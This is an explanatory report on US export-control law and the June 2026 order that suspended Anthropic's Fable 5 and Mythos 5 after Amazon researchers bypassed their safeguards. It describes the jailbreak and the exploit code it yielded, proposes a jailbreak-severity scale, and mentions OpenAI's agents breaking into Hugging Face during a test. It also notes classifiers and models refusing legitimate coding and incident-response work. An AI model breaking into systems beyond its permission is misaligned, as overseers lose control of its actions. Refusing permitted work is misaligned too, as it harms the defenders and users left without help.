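BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include both the actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States and the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the second kind, called a "deemed export", as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in California therefore counts as exporting them to that country. The deemed export rule applies to source code, which programmers write and read, but not to object code, which computers run.

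*Section 734.15* of the Code of Federal Regulations also defines "release." A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing. BIS adopted these definitions in 2016 in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, which explains that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because nothing has been revealed.

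Export controls apply to a customer abroad only if a covered item leaves the country. They apply to a foreign customer in the United States only if someone reveals technology or source code to that customer. The covered item could be the model's weights, its outputs, or access to the running model.

### The weights

The weights fit export control law best. Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology item, and the Harvard essay likewise concludes that giving someone access to them is probably a release. Anthropic would be exporting the weights if it copied them to a computer in another country, and letting a foreign engineer in San Francisco open them would probably be a deemed export.

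Customers of a hosted model never get the weights, so an export control on the weights would restrict foreign employees but not ordinary users. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and would over time make it harder for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

Whether weights count as "technology" is also uncertain. The old 4E091 entry classified them as technology, since the letter E in a list number marks technology and D marks software. With the entry gone, a company could argue that weights are more like object code, because they run on a machine and people cannot read them. If that were right, showing them to a foreign employee in the United States would not be a deemed export, but sending them abroad would still be an export, since object code is exempt only from the deemed-export rule.

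### The outputs

A model's answers reach the customer, so they are clearly released, but it is less clear whether they count as technology. The EAR define technology as information necessary for activities such as the development or use of an item the rules cover. Rozenshtein suggests that this arguably includes an answer that helps someone build or operate equipment or software for cyberattacks.

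This theory covers dangerous answers, but most answers, such as a recipe or a translation, are harmless and contain nothing that BIS controls. To justify blocking every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that the model's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

The Harvard essay also objects that Commerce did not write its letter this way. The letter required a licence for the two named models without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone make. A user could at most potentially obtain an answer that the model has not yet written, and BIS has said that this is not a release. A narrower letter that named kinds of output would have been easier to defend and would have left the models online for everything else.

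### Access to the running model

If Commerce cannot base a complete ban on the model's weights or outputs, it has to argue that using the model is itself an export. Its past statements weigh against that argument. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar position on hosted software, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company could let foreigners use commercial software on a US server without exporting it, as long as they could not download the software and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

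That description nearly fits a hosted AI model. Because of the exception for "controlled technology," a particular answer from the model might be an export even if the service as a whole is not. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but courts generally expect it to explain why, and a short letter to one company is poorly suited to that explanation.

BIS took a different approach in November 2026, when it wanted to limit how Chinese companies used American chips in other countries. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The legal trigger is still moving the chips or changing their use. Wiley's lawyers think the rule narrows the old position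 on cloud computing without overturning it. The rule is weak evidence against the June theory, because BIS would have had less need for it if remote use were already an export. But BIS may simply have found chips easier to police.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed that rule. BIS therefore does not always decide how to use its legal power over exports.

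### The argument from distillation

The best argument for treating access to a model as an export is distillation, in which a developer copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without needing the weights. Anthropic has complained that foreign developers such as DeepSeek did this to its models. The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will therefore argue that access gives away the technology, though more slowly than exporting the weights would.

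The essay replies by comparing models to object code. The EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it through slow and difficult work. The essay argues that if the chance of reverse engineering does not make access to object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make access to a model a release.

This argument is persuasive for foreigners who are in the United States. It is less persuasive for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country has long counted as an export. A better argument for them is that a distilled copy is a new model, which somebody has to train with a great many answers and a lot of computing power. A customer who asks ten questions a day obtains almost nothing of the original. Distillation might justify limits on customers who send huge numbers of prompts, but not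 treating every foreign user as an exporter's customer.

### Published software and free speech

The EAR do not apply to information and software that have been "published" under § 734.7. The Harvard essay calls this exception a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls, because it covers widely disseminated software and Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public. The exception would not cover Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use.

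The argument is risky even for Fable 5. Anthropic let the public use the model but did not give anyone a copy. If using a hosted model means receiving the software, Anthropic published Fable 5 but also exported it to everyone abroad who used it before the letter arrived. Otherwise, there was no export, and Anthropic does not need the exception. The position that there was no export is simpler and fits better with BIS's opinions on cloud services.

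Another limit protects "informational materials", a sanctions-law category that includes books and films. This limit applies to one of the two provisions in the letter, because § 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using that subsection to control any technology that the sanctions statute protects. The Harvard essay, however, treats the EAR as lacking this limit. Whether an AI model counts as informational material is an open question, which one plaintiff raised in a lawsuit over the order.

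Export control may also raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. A confidential letter that takes effect immediately, with no public standard, offers very few of those protections.

### How far apart the commentators are

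Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release. But both accept that BIS can control weights, and both doubt that it can control remote use. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

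Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay differ partly because he wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which authority Commerce was using. He asked what export-control law could support. The Harvard essay examined the letter's text and is the better guide to whether the letter was lawful.

The legal case for the government comes mainly from these critics, who set out the arguments that Commerce might make. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the order publicly by arguing that the model was dangerous and that Anthropic had refused to fix it, but neither point shows that a prompt is an export. Based on the published arguments, Commerce's case was fairly strong for foreign employees who could access the weights and weak for customers.

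### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered closing this gap. The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill, would let Commerce regulate "remote access" as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of the internet or another network to access an item that is under US jurisdiction and in a different physical location from that person. Commerce would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

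Under this definition, it would no longer matter whether a prompt releases anything, nor would it matter where the user is. A French student in Chicago who used a model on a server in Virginia would be a foreign person reaching an item in another location, so the bill would cover the student as well as users in France. Commerce would have to keep congressional committees informed of any regulations it planned, but would not need their approval.

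The bill would not set a standard for when a model is too dangerous, or a deadline for lifting a restriction. BIS would probably have to amend its regulations before it could send letters about remote access, since § 744.22 mentions only exports, reexports and transfers.

The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee.

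Rozenshtein takes the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use, since otherwise the House would not have thought the bill necessary. The vote is only weak support for his view, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

### Why Americans are out of reach

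Even under the new bill, export control would not stop Americans, including criminals, from using a model in the United States that BIS had forbidden to every foreigner. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the deemed-export rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", a group that includes recognised refugees. The EAR also regulate "in-country transfers", but these are changes of user or use within a foreign country.

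In June Americans lost access anyway, because Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities and so shut the models down for everyone. A developer that checked its customers' identities could have obeyed the same letter and kept serving Americans. Identity checks help prevent misuse, but they also make an export control less effective at taking a model offline completely.

Export control is also poorly suited to stopping accidents inside a developer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, no foreign customer was using the model. BIS might have barred foreign employees from the project, but it could not have used export rules to make OpenAI's American staff stop the test.

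### Weights that are already public

An export control can work against an open-weight model only before its release. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, so it could try to stop an American developer from posting weights online. A letter would have a stronger basis in that case than it had in June, because foreigners would receive the weights themselves. The free-speech objection would also be stronger, because the government would be preventing publication.

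Once a model is published, the government largely loses its legal power to stop the model's spread through export controls, because the EAR does not cover published software. Stopping it also becomes impractical, since anyone with a copy can share it. The exclusion for published software would also make it hard to use the EAR against open weights from a Chinese developer, even if American technology had helped to produce them.

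Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because a large model needs powerful hardware to run at scale. The November rule applies to data centres that provide companies in the restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule could slow a company that wanted to train a rival model or run thousands of copies of a published one, but it would not stop a small group of hackers from running a downloaded model on computers they already owned.

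## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night, and public access to Fable 5 did not resume until July 1. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

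### How the warning reached officials

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, and officials knew about the release in advance. In the weeks before, the company, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

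Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had announced the date several times and the government had not objected. The difference matters little legally, because the June 2 executive order created no approval that could have bound Commerce. In both accounts, officials had a chance to raise concerns before the model's public release.

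Some officials already distrusted Anthropic over who was getting Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One addition was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials considered export controls then but held off once Anthropic ended the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). The NSA was reportedly still pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. These discussions may explain how Commerce could produce a letter so quickly.

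Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, Herrera and Nolan report. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system, but the Commerce Department administers export controls. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

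Officials learned of the bypass from a chief executive two days after the launch, rather than from the government's own testing, even though CAISI had a partnership with Anthropic to test models before release. They may have sought this information, since a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

### The day of the letter

The main events of June 12, in Eastern time, were these:

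- Early in the day: officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, by an administration official's account.
- 1 p.m.: the government calls to give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account. The caller cites a national security threat but gives no details.
- 5:21 p.m.: Commerce's letter arrives and takes effect at once.
- About 10 p.m.: users lose access.

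Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. In Axios' hour-by-hour account, the deadline was given in the earlier phone call, so it had expired almost three hours before the letter arrived.

The letter applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it cut off access to the two models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

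Officials told reporters that the problem was a jailbreak, but Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* points out that the letter did not mention cybersecurity. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the military-intelligence risk. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used its power over emerging technologies under the 2018 act. Some websites wrongly give the order's legal basis as 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defence procurement law.

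### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Senior officials described the export controls as a last resort. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the June 2 order, and thought the company did not take their concerns seriously enough.

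A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details of the problem. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was available. An official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while the Anthropic source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

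In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and it did not do so until the letter arrived. The accounts differ on how much officials had explained by then and whether Anthropic would have repaired the safeguards with more time. Most of the evidence on these points comes from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome. Even so, a developer could reasonably ask for details before withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, and 90 minutes left little time to provide them.

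### How dangerous the finding was

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Amazon's finding that Fable 5, with its safeguards bypassed, identified a number of software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's June 12 statement had mentioned the flaws, calling them minor and previously known, but not the exploit code.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested, at least eight, could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

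These tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have obtained by developing the technique further. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. The public evidence does not support Fox Business's report that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities.

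The government's better argument concerns the capability that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to restrict. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, a small hole in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than a large one in a weaker model's, because the next hole might expose much more of Fable 5's capability. Anthropic replied that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. The company relies on several layers of defence, including monitoring to detect and stop attacks that get past the first.

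Officials also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, according to a Semafor report that Nolan cites. That would have made the case for urgency much stronger. But Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

CAISI's view is awkward for its parent department, Commerce. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's original safeguards and those added after the order, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. Both statements could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but the model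 was too powerful to risk any failure. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did without seeing its assessment.

### Objections from experts, Congress and a customer

On June 14 a group led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and leaders signed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026). They argued that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while China's models were only months behind. They also called Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This claim is broader than Anthropic's comparison tests, which covered only the outputs in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model.

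Representatives Sam Liccardo, Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin wrote to Lutnick on June 18. They asked twelve questions and wanted answers by June 26. Liccardo's office published the letter. No written reply appears to be public, but officials have addressed parts of the letter elsewhere.

| Questions | What the members asked | What officials have said |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Which laws Commerce relied on, and whether it followed the required process | Kessler said that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one |
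| 3–4 | What evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, and who ran the technical tests | Kessler pointed to CAISI |
| 5 | Whether other models had the same ability and had faced the same tests | An official told Axios that no other model exceeded the level of Mythos |
| 6–7 | When officials first raised the concern, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem | Sacks said that Anthropic had the chance and refused |
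| 8–11 | What would end the restriction or earn a licence, how soon, and who would decide | Lutnick lifted the order after BIS evaluated the risks again |
| 12 | Whether other developers would receive similar letters | Kessler said that BIS had "tools" to limit models if companies did not follow the June 2 order |

Kessler's answer about other developers has the widest consequences because it makes export control a possible penalty for declining a review that the June 2 order describes as voluntary.

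Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had been building Fable 5 into its products but lost access because it employed developers in Canada, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. In its complaint, Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

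According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion dropped the case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, after the models came back. The suit did not settle whether Commerce had acted lawfully. When an emergency order lasts less than three weeks, a court will often have little time to rule on it, unless it grants an injunction early.

### How the models came back

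Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington by June 14, but the talks ended two days later with the controls still in place. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick while Amodei kept to a hands-off role, which reduced friction.

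On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the controls even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Commerce probably found Mythos 5 easier to release because it knew who the users would be.

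Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. It does so in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

Lutnick's letter of June 30 listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific:

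- Government testers will get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under the June 2 order.
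- Anthropic will create teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The early-access promise applies to broad releases, so it may not cover a model that Anthropic used only internally or gave to a small group, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

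### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks partly by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak may unlock only something harmless, because Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block many safe requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 was minor.

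The company also proposed a more detailed scale for scoring jailbreaks on four criteria. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
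| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low for capability gain because weaker models matched it, and low for breadth because it unlocked only one kind of behaviour. The public accounts lack the detail needed to score it on the other two criteria. Anthropic promised to begin emergency measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, for example if attackers were using one to cripple power grids or banks.

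The scale would have given both sides a common vocabulary on June 12, but it might not have settled their dispute. The proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores or what result should lead a government to act. The scale also rates known jailbreaks, whereas officials were worried about what somebody might find next.

### The order as a first response

Commerce acted about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after receiving the letter. Few government powers work that fast. But Fable 5 had already been public for three days, and an attacker who found the bypass at launch could have used it that whole time.

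The order was fast but imprecise. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, which was not an obvious reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted partners who already had permission to use its cyber abilities. Commerce could have listed approved users on June 12, as it did two weeks later. It might have doubted Anthropic's vetting after the dispute over the Korean company, but that would justify removing only some partners.

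The first letter was not unreasonable just because the evidence was thin, since an official who hears of a serious threat on a Thursday cannot wait for a complete investigation. Keeping Fable 5 offline for 18 days is harder to justify, because Anthropic had said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and government testers could have checked that claim within days.

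Defenders lost tools they were using to find and repair flaws, and users in allied countries lost access, while attackers could still use other models. Some of the disruption continued after July 1 because the new classifier blocked more legitimate work. Strict safeguards can hurt defenders in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many requests, according to a letter from five senators that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published on August 3.

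Officials also gave Anthropic no consistent condition to meet. Sacks said that fixing the jailbreak would let Fable 5 return, but the letter was about diversion to foreign military intelligence. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A better classifier would meet Sacks's condition but not this official's. The five senators asked the administration to publish criteria that distinguish isolated jailbreaks and fixable flaws from unacceptable capabilities, and to give companies deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal.

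## Emergency powers, procurement bans and the proposed shutdown law

Export control cannot stop a developer from serving Americans, so officials who wanted to close a purely domestic service would have to use older emergency laws. Most of these also require a foreign connection. Section 706 of the Communications Act might let the president close such a service, but only during a war or the threat of one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House, would create a direct power to shut models down once something had gone wrong.

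| Power | Who acts, and when | Speed | What it can do | Could it stop a US developer serving only Americans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat | Hours or days | Block dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | No, except on an untested reading |
| Executive Order 13873 | The commerce secretary, after finding a serious risk in a foreign adversary's technology | Usually months | Ban or restrict that technology in the United States | No |
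| Defense Production Act | The president or a department head, to meet a national defence need | Days or weeks | Put government orders first; demand information | Not directly |
| Section 706 | The president, after proclaiming a war or threat of war | Hours | Close or take over wire communication facilities | Possibly |
| Computer-crime law | Prosecutors, with evidence of a crime; judges sign the warrants | Days to years | Arrest people, seize equipment, punish offenders | No |
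| Supply-chain exclusion | The defense secretary, after finding a supply-chain risk | At once | Keep a supplier out of certain government purchases | No |

### Sanctions and foreign technology

IEEPA, passed in 1977, is the basis of most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control usually writes and enforces the rules, and anyone who deliberately breaks them faces up to 20 years in prison.

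IEEPA suits hosted models better than export control in one respect, because officials don't have to show that a customer received a copy of anything. According to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June order, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. If an existing emergency covered a hacking group or a hostile country's companies, the Treasury could almost immediately forbid American developers to serve them.

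The main legal weakness of using IEEPA is an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. The exemption bars the president from using the law to regulate trade in "informational materials", even indirectly. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. Most of what a model produces is text, images and code, so a developer could make a similar argument. The government might reply that a working exploit is a tool rather than information, but that argument would justify blocking only a few dangerous answers rather than a whole service.

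IEEPA also requires a foreign interest. Large developers often have foreign investors, and courts have read "any interest" broadly, so a government lawyer might argue that those investments give the president power over a developer's domestic business. The argument would be weak, because the threat must also come largely from abroad. A flaw in an American model's safeguards does not meet that requirement unless foreign attackers are exploiting it.

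Trump issued Executive Order 13873 under IEEPA in 2019. It covers information and communications technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs, so it does not apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. Commerce used it in June 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Commerce could also use it against a Chinese developer that offered Americans a dangerous hosted model, which is useful because export controls do not cover what comes into the country. But the supplier usually gets 30 days to respond, and a decision can take about six months. The exemption for informational materials also applies, since the order depends on IEEPA.

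### Making a developer help

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Presidents have delegated this power to department heads. The act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an official could probably require a developer to scan a power grid's software before serving its other customers.

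This is almost the opposite of a stop order. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it to compel Anthropic to supply its models without usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and a lawyer might stretch that power to cover reserving a model for defenders. But before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A model's answers are not obviously scarce, although the chips that produce them may be.

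The Defense Production Act would be more useful for finding out what a model can do. Section 705 lets the government demand information, issue subpoenas and inspect records, and a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. President Joe Biden used the act in October 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A new order could require a developer to hand over test results for an unreleased model, which federal officials now see only if the developer chooses to share them.

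Such a demand has to help the government administer the act. Asking whether military suppliers can depend on a model probably qualifies, but a permanent reporting system for all AI developers is harder to defend. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 has separate rules for radio and for wires. The president can close radio stations and certain other transmitters in a national emergency, but this would have little effect on a data centre. The president must proclaim a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States before closing a facility for wire communication. The government can also take the facility over if it pays compensation. No court or agency has to approve the order first.

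The government could argue that a data centre answering prompts over fibre-optic cable is a wire communication facility. The developer would reply that its servers compute answers rather than carry messages, and that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs. No president is known to have used the power against an internet service, so the outcome is uncertain. The president could avoid the question by closing the cables that connect the data centre, but this would also cut off every other business that uses them.

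The requirement of war is the bigger obstacle. A test report showing that a model can write exploits would not meet it, though a hostile state's preparations to attack the power grid with an American model might.

### Prosecuting intruders

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and take information, or to deliberately damage one with malicious code. Prosecutors do not need a foreign connection, so they can charge an American who commits these crimes at home with a downloaded open-weight model. They can also ask a judge for a warrant to seize the computers involved. They often cannot bring foreign hackers to trial because the hackers' governments will not extradite them.

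Anti-hacking law is of little use against a developer. A company that sells a capable model has not broken into anything, and prosecutors could charge it with helping a hacker only if they could show that it meant to help. Even when a developer's own AI agents break into a system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, prosecutors would have to prove that a person intended the access, because they cannot charge the model.

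### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The supply-chain designation of Anthropic arose from a dispute about contract terms. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, the same day Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the department's terms.

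It refused. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws:

- **10 U.S.C. § 3252** lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.
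- **41 U.S.C. § 4713**, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, also allows exclusion from government purchases. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear a challenge to its use.

Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that § 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

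Lin's evidence on the Pentagon's motives is strong. The department's entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, although department rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The government also dropped its early claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, once it was clear that the company had no access to models running on military systems.

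The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 designation and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution.

The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while § 4713 refers to "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" one. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange or control, with no bad motive required. Its decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.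 But the different wording cannot explain why the two courts disagreed about the Constitution.

Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that this reading makes any contractor a risk if it can enforce usage limits that the department finds unreasonable. That reading might also cover a developer that refused to remove its safeguards against hacking for a military customer, even though those safeguards protect everyone else. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

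On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In mid-November the case was still open and the § 4713 designation still stood.

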